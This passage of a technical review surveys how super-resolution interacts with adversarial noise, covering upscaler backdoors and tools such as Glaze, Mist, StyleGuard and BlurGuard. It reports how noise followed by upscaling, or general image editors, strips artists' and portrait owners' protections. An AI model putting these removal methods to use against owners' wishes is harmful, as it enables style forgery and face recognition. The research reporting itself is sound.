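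A user can measure a network's sensitivity by running the attack of Choi and colleagues on a few dozen typical pictures and dividing the output error by the input error. Comparing this ratio across several candidate networks shows which one amplifies perturbations least. The ratio is a poor test for tampering, since untampered networks such as ESRGAN also do badly.

Backdoors are the hardest to find, because the network behaves normally on every picture without the trigger. The user can test known triggers, such as corner patches and colour shifts, but can't test every possible one. Reid and colleagues plan detectors that check pictures for suspicious statistics and frequency patterns. Until such detectors are shown to work, the safest option for a critical system is to train the upscaler from scratch on pictures from a trusted source. This is practical with a small network such as SESR-M2,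 which has about 10,000 weights.

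## Enlarging images that carry protective noise

Protective noise is an adversarial perturbation that the owner of an image adds before sharing it. The mathematics is the same as in an attack on a classifier. Someone who wants to use the image against the owner's wishes may run an upscaler to remove the noise. Some owners want to stop software from recognising a person or an object, while others, mostly artists, want to stop a generative model from learning their style. In tests so far, upscaling has had little effect on noise that prevents recognition but has greatly weakened noise that protects style.

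### Keeping small pictures unrecognisable

Small photographs used to offer some privacy, because classifiers do badly with few pixels. In *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free*, Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues (2022) show how super-resolution removes that privacy. They gave a commercial recognition service 1,000 celebrity portraits from the CelebA face dataset, each 16 × 16 pixels, and it recognised none of them. After a super-resolution network built for faces enlarged the portraits to 128 × 128 pixels, the service recognised them all.

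They then looked for noise that an owner could add without knowing which upscaler the other side would use. They tried two ways of making it:

- Perturb the full-size picture, shrink it by averaging each block of pixels, and share only the small version. An upscaler that learned to restore originals from small copies should then restore the perturbation too.
- Train a small classifier on small images and compute the perturbation directly on the small picture.

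For faces, they computed a single visible pattern on three small networks, added it to the portraits and shrank them. The service recognised none of the enlarged 128 × 128 portraits. On FaceScrub, another face collection, it named at most 1.7% of perturbed faces after enlargement by a factor of 2 or 4, although it still detected a face in over 99% of them. Some of these failures would have occurred without the noise, since the service named only 33% of unperturbed faces enlarged by a factor of 4 with RCAN, compared with 86% for CAR, a network with a high PSNR.

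The same problem affects the tests on ImageNet, where the noise came from the single-step gradient-sign attack. The classifier ResNet-101 got all the pictures right at full size. Rajabi and colleagues measured the fooling rate only on pictures that it also got right when they were enlarged without noise. The table gives percentages for a noise budget of 0.03, about 8 levels out of 255. The last column combines the other two, on the assumption that the noise never corrects a mistake.

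| Upscaler | Accuracy, clean and enlarged | Fooling rate among the correct ones | Accuracy, perturbed and enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAR, factor 2 | 86 | 60 | 34 |
| RCAN, factor 2 | 70 | 58 | 29 |
| CAR, factor 4 | 39 | 59 | 16 |

At a factor of 4, enlargement alone makes the classifier fail on 61% of the pictures, so the noise can cause far fewer additional failures than at a factor of 2. The rates were similar for ResNet-152, a classifier that was not used to compute the noise.

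The paper's headline figure, a fooling rate of 95.8%, comes from noise computed directly on pictures of 56 × 56 pixels, which CAR then enlarged by a factor of 4. The owner's classifier had only ten classes, while the target classifier had a thousand. The test used 300 pictures, again chosen because ResNet-101 classified their clean enlarged versions correctly, so the error rate without noise was zero. If the 39% accuracy from the table held for such pictures in general, the noise would lower it to about 2%. The two classifiers also shared training pictures, which may have helped noise made with the first work on the second.

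Part of the effect comes from the upscaler. The noise changed the small pictures by a typical 8 levels and the enlarged ones by about 21. Attacks on super-resolution networks exploit the same amplification, but this noise wasn't designed to target the upscaler. Rajabi and colleagues didn't test random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage depends on the pattern. They also leave open why noise learned on small pictures works so well.

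Classifiers trained to resist attacks were harder to fool. The abstract gives a fooling rate of more than 71.5% for them, but this holds only for an enlargement factor of 2 and an ℓ2 budget of 6, twice the budget used to train the classifier. With the same budget, the rate was 63.6% at a factor of 4. With a budget of 3, it was 31.4% at a factor of 2 and 27.6% at a factor of 4. Enlargement still removed little of the noise, since the full-size perturbed images had fooled the same classifier 71.5% of the time with a budget of 6 and 33.5% with a budget of 3.

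These results seem to contradict the 2019 defence, in which EDSR undid most attacks that were designed without taking it into account. The change of scale probably explains much of the difference, because here the upscaler only enlarges a small picture to the classifier's usual size. If the owner computed the noise at that size and then shrank the picture, enlarging it returns the noise pattern to its original scale.

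### How Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth work

To imitate an artist, a forger usually fine-tunes a text-to-image model by training it a little further on a few of the artist's pictures. The model has an encoder, which compresses each picture into a smaller block of numbers, and a denoiser, which works on the compressed version. Style protections disrupt either the encoder or the denoiser.

Glaze attacks the encoder. It picks a different style for the artwork x, repaints the work in that style to get x*, and looks for a perturbation ρ that minimises

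‖E(x + ρ) − E(x*)‖² + α · max(0, LPIPS(x + ρ, x) − p)

where E is the encoder. The first term makes the protected picture look to the model like the repainted one. The second term is a penalty, with weight α, that applies once the visible change exceeds a limit p. A model trained on such pictures should learn the wrong style. Mist also attacks the encoder, but it steers every picture towards the same unrelated image and limits the change per pixel.

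Anti-DreamBooth maximises the denoiser's prediction error instead. Fine-tuning could train the denoiser to handle the perturbation, so the program alternates between fine-tuning its own copy of the model and updating the perturbation. Its developers wanted to prevent fake pictures of particular people, but it also works against style imitation.

### The user study

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested all three tools on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available model, on 18 protected pictures, with and without first trying to remove the noise. One removal method adds random noise to the protected picture and then enlarges it with a diffusion upscaler trained on noisy images.

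Paid online raters compared each result with one from a model trained on the unprotected originals. They judged picture quality and closeness to the artist's style separately. A score of 50% means raters had no preference, so the protection had no visible effect, and a score near 0% means the protection worked. Each cell gives the score for quality, then for style.

| Processing of the protected art | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
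|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 / 21.8 | 22.2 / 30.8 | 9.0 / 19.4 |
| Random noise only | 20.6 / 31.2 | 29.6 / 35.4 | 21.0 / 35.4 |
| Diffusion purifier | 26.6 / 31.0 | 32.0 / 37.6 | 35.8 / 37.4 |
| Random noise, then diffusion upscaler | 45.0 / 44.0 | 39.4 / 41.6 | 42.8 / 44.2 |
| Best of four methods | 56.6 / 52.4 | 56.6 / 51.2 | 62.0 / 53.4 |

Noise followed by upscaling removed most of the protection, but not all of it. Each figure is based on 500 votes, so its margin of error is at least 4 points, and all six scores in that row are more than 4 points below 50%. The last row somewhat overstates the forger's success because it compares the raters' favourite of four attempts with a single attempt on unprotected art. However, a real forger can also try several methods and keep the best picture.

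Combining random noise with upscaling worked much better than using either alone, because noise by itself only covers the perturbation and upscaling by itself largely preserves it. Compressing the image as a JPEG before upscaling, which Glaze's developers had already tested, worked less well because the upscaler magnified the compression artefacts. Processing unprotected originals the same way did no visible harm. Raters preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style.

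Protection varied widely between artists. For one contemporary artist, the quality score under Glaze and Mist reached only 12% after upscaling. The model imitated this artist poorly even from unprotected pictures, so the tools may have had little to do with the low score. Glaze was also weak before anyone tried to remove it. Its developers' evaluation implied a score of at most 10% on this scale, but an ordinary fine-tuning script gave 22% for quality and 31% for style. The developers had used a different script, and artists can't control which one a forger uses.

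### What the developers replied

The argument had begun a year earlier with IMPRESS, a method for removing Glaze's noise. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) argued that the method had little effect for artists not already well represented in the model's training data, that its evaluation metrics were flawed, and that it made imitation from clean pictures worse. To meet these objections, Hönig and colleagues used human raters and included lesser-known artists. Upscaling scored 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones, so fame made no clear difference.

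Glaze's developers acknowledge that the upscaling attack showed significant results against all three tools. They released version 2.1 with what they call short-term changes to resist it. They tested this version against their own reconstruction of the attack and could not guarantee that the reconstruction matched the original. They also published examples of pictures on which the upscaler does badly, and they say the critics may underestimate artists' resilience and how far artists will go to protect their work.

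Hönig and colleagues tested two other updates, Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2, on the work of one artist who draws in a cartoon style, and upscaling again led to near-perfect imitations. One artist is a small sample, and protection may be easier to remove from cartoons. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that busy textures hide a perturbation from removal methods, while flat areas of colour make it easy to separate from the picture.

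### Protections designed to survive upscaling

Newer tools take the upscaler into account when they compute the noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StyleGuard*, add random noise to the protected picture, as a remover would, and include a term that maximises

average of ‖n − f(x′ₜ, t)‖²

Here n is the noise in the picture x′ at step t of the denoising process, and f is the prediction made by an upscaler or purifier drawn from a small collection. If the prediction is wrong, the upscaler should strengthen the perturbation instead of removing it. StyleGuard also shifts the average and spread of the picture's features, which carry much of its style. It evaluates the upscaling term at one random step at a time, because a gradient through the whole process would need too much memory.

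Li and colleagues tested StyleGuard with a noise budget of 8/255 and an upscaler whose design differs from the one used to compute the noise. Their precision score measures the share of generated pictures that resemble those from a model trained on clean art. After noise and upscaling, it was 0.60 for unprotected art, 0.60 for Glaze, 0.45 for Mist and 0.00 for StyleGuard. StyleGuard would have scored 0.10 without the upscaling term, so most of the reduction came from the other terms. They concede that StyleGuard does less well against commercial upscalers and against LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

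A later test suggests that this weakness is serious. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six protections, including StyleGuard, to 300 artworks and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with LoRA on each. They counted an artwork as protected if its score reached the level at which raters judged about half of the imitations to have lost the style or to be too distorted to use. With no attempt to remove the protection, a single method and strength protected about 82% of artworks by two measures of style and 90% by a measure of image quality. After noise was added and the images were upscaled, the best single method protected only 54% and 47% by the style measures and 55% by the quality measure, even at a budget of 18/255.

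StyleGuard was one of the six, so it did no better than this, even with more than twice the budget used in the earlier test. The two studies use different measures, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned on ten pictures per artist instead of one, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. The November 2026 result is the better guide for an artist who expects forgers to use LoRA. Neither it nor the 2024 user study covers Glaze 2.1.

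Artists have had no way to check how well a tool protects a particular picture. Kang and colleagues built a predictor that does this in about a quarter of the time needed to fine-tune a model. It measures the artwork and a short trial protection, then chooses the weakest noise that should be enough. If no method looks strong enough, it warns the artist. When the predictor was applied to removal by upscaling, it gave warnings for about 40% to 57% of artworks, depending on the measure. By one style measure, full-strength noise protected 33% of the artworks with a warning and 74% of the others. Artists can use the predictor to find the pictures most at risk before posting them online, though it can't make the noise survive.

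Upscaling alone is therefore a weak test for any of these tools. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that its protection withstands random noise and super-resolution, but it lists them as separate tests and leaves out the combination of the two, which did the most damage in the user study.

### Photographs that someone shrinks first

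Similar noise is meant to stop people from altering personal photographs with AI editors. *BlurGuard* (2025) keeps most of its noise at low frequencies and tests it against seven removal methods, including JPEG compression followed by upscaling. For each picture, it counts only the method that worked best, which is a stricter test than an average. The earlier protections failed this test, while BlurGuard remained effective. Some methods made edits of BlurGuard-protected photographs worse, because they discarded fine detail of the photograph along with the little fine noise present.

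Editors also shrink most photographs before editing them. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, calculate that an editor may reduce the width of a 12-megapixel photograph by a factor of 1.7 to 7.1, and the owner doesn't know the factor. If the noise has equal energy at all frequencies, shrinking by a factor of s keeps 1/s² of that energy, so a factor of 3 leaves one ninth. In their measurements, noise computed at full size changed the edited picture by an LPIPS distance of 0.157 without shrinking, 0.077 at a factor of 2 and 0.044 at a factor of 3.

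Averaging over random scales, as in EOT, protects images better in the middle of the range than at the ends. Guo and colleagues instead aim each optimisation step at the scale where the noise is currently weakest. On two recent image editors, their method caused 2.3 to 2.4 times as much disruption at the worst scale as the strongest earlier protection.

Someone trying to remove protective noise can also shrink the picture, then use super-resolution to restore the lost detail. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) finds that shrinking alone disables most portrait protections, but it lowers the resolution and leaves some noise behind. Running an ordinary upscaler directly on the protected portrait often fails and can add artefacts to the face. The paper's method shrinks the portrait and then rebuilds it region by region.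 The natural defence against this method would be noise that survives shrinking.

### Removals that no longer need an upscaler

By early 2026, upscaling was no longer the strongest way to remove protective noise. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general image-editing models, guided by a short text instruction, against six kinds of protection. The general models did better than specialised removal methods, including noise followed by upscaling, in all four comparisons. Larger and newer models also removed more, so protections that work today may fail without anyone designing an attack on them. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that its purifier makes fine-tuning work again on pictures protected by Mist and by PhotoGuard, another encoder attack.

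Pleimling and colleagues also tried StyleGuard's strategy with two protections, building the remover into the computation of the noise. The remover still removed the noise. They see more promise in low-frequency noise, as in BlurGuard. Their example, a watermark called VINE that uses low frequencies, was harder for the general models to remove, but cropping 0.7% of the picture destroyed it.

### Why the outcomes differ

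Part of the difference comes from how the upscaler handles the pixels it receives. A regression network stays close to them, so it enlarges the noise along with the picture. A diffusion upscaler can redraw the detail, but in the user study it needed added random noise to do so. Rajabi and colleagues didn't test a diffusion upscaler or add random noise, so their results don't show that recognition noise would survive either one.

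A forger only needs brushwork that looks right, so invented strokes in the artist's manner work as well as real ones, whereas someone trying to identify a person needs the true face. A generative upscaler that redraws a portrait of 16 × 16 pixels may remove the identity along with the noise. When the picture is very small, removing noise should therefore be harder for recognition than for style, though nobody has compared the two directly. At full size, this added difficulty disappears because the pixels already contain the face.

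The remover has the advantage of timing in both cases, because the owner has to choose the noise before publishing, while anyone who saves the picture can wait for a better method. Suppose each new removal method has an independent 20% chance of defeating a protection. The chance that the protection survives five methods is then about 33%. Uploading a better-protected copy doesn't help if an archive still holds the old one. The methods in the user study relied on tools that existed before the protections came out, so some forgers may not have had to wait.

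Because protective noise offers no lasting guarantee, Rajabi and colleagues consider it better suited to hindering recognition across a whole population than to protecting one person. Hönig and colleagues warn that false confidence in a tool can leave artists worse off than having no tool, if it persuades them to post work they would otherwise have kept offline.
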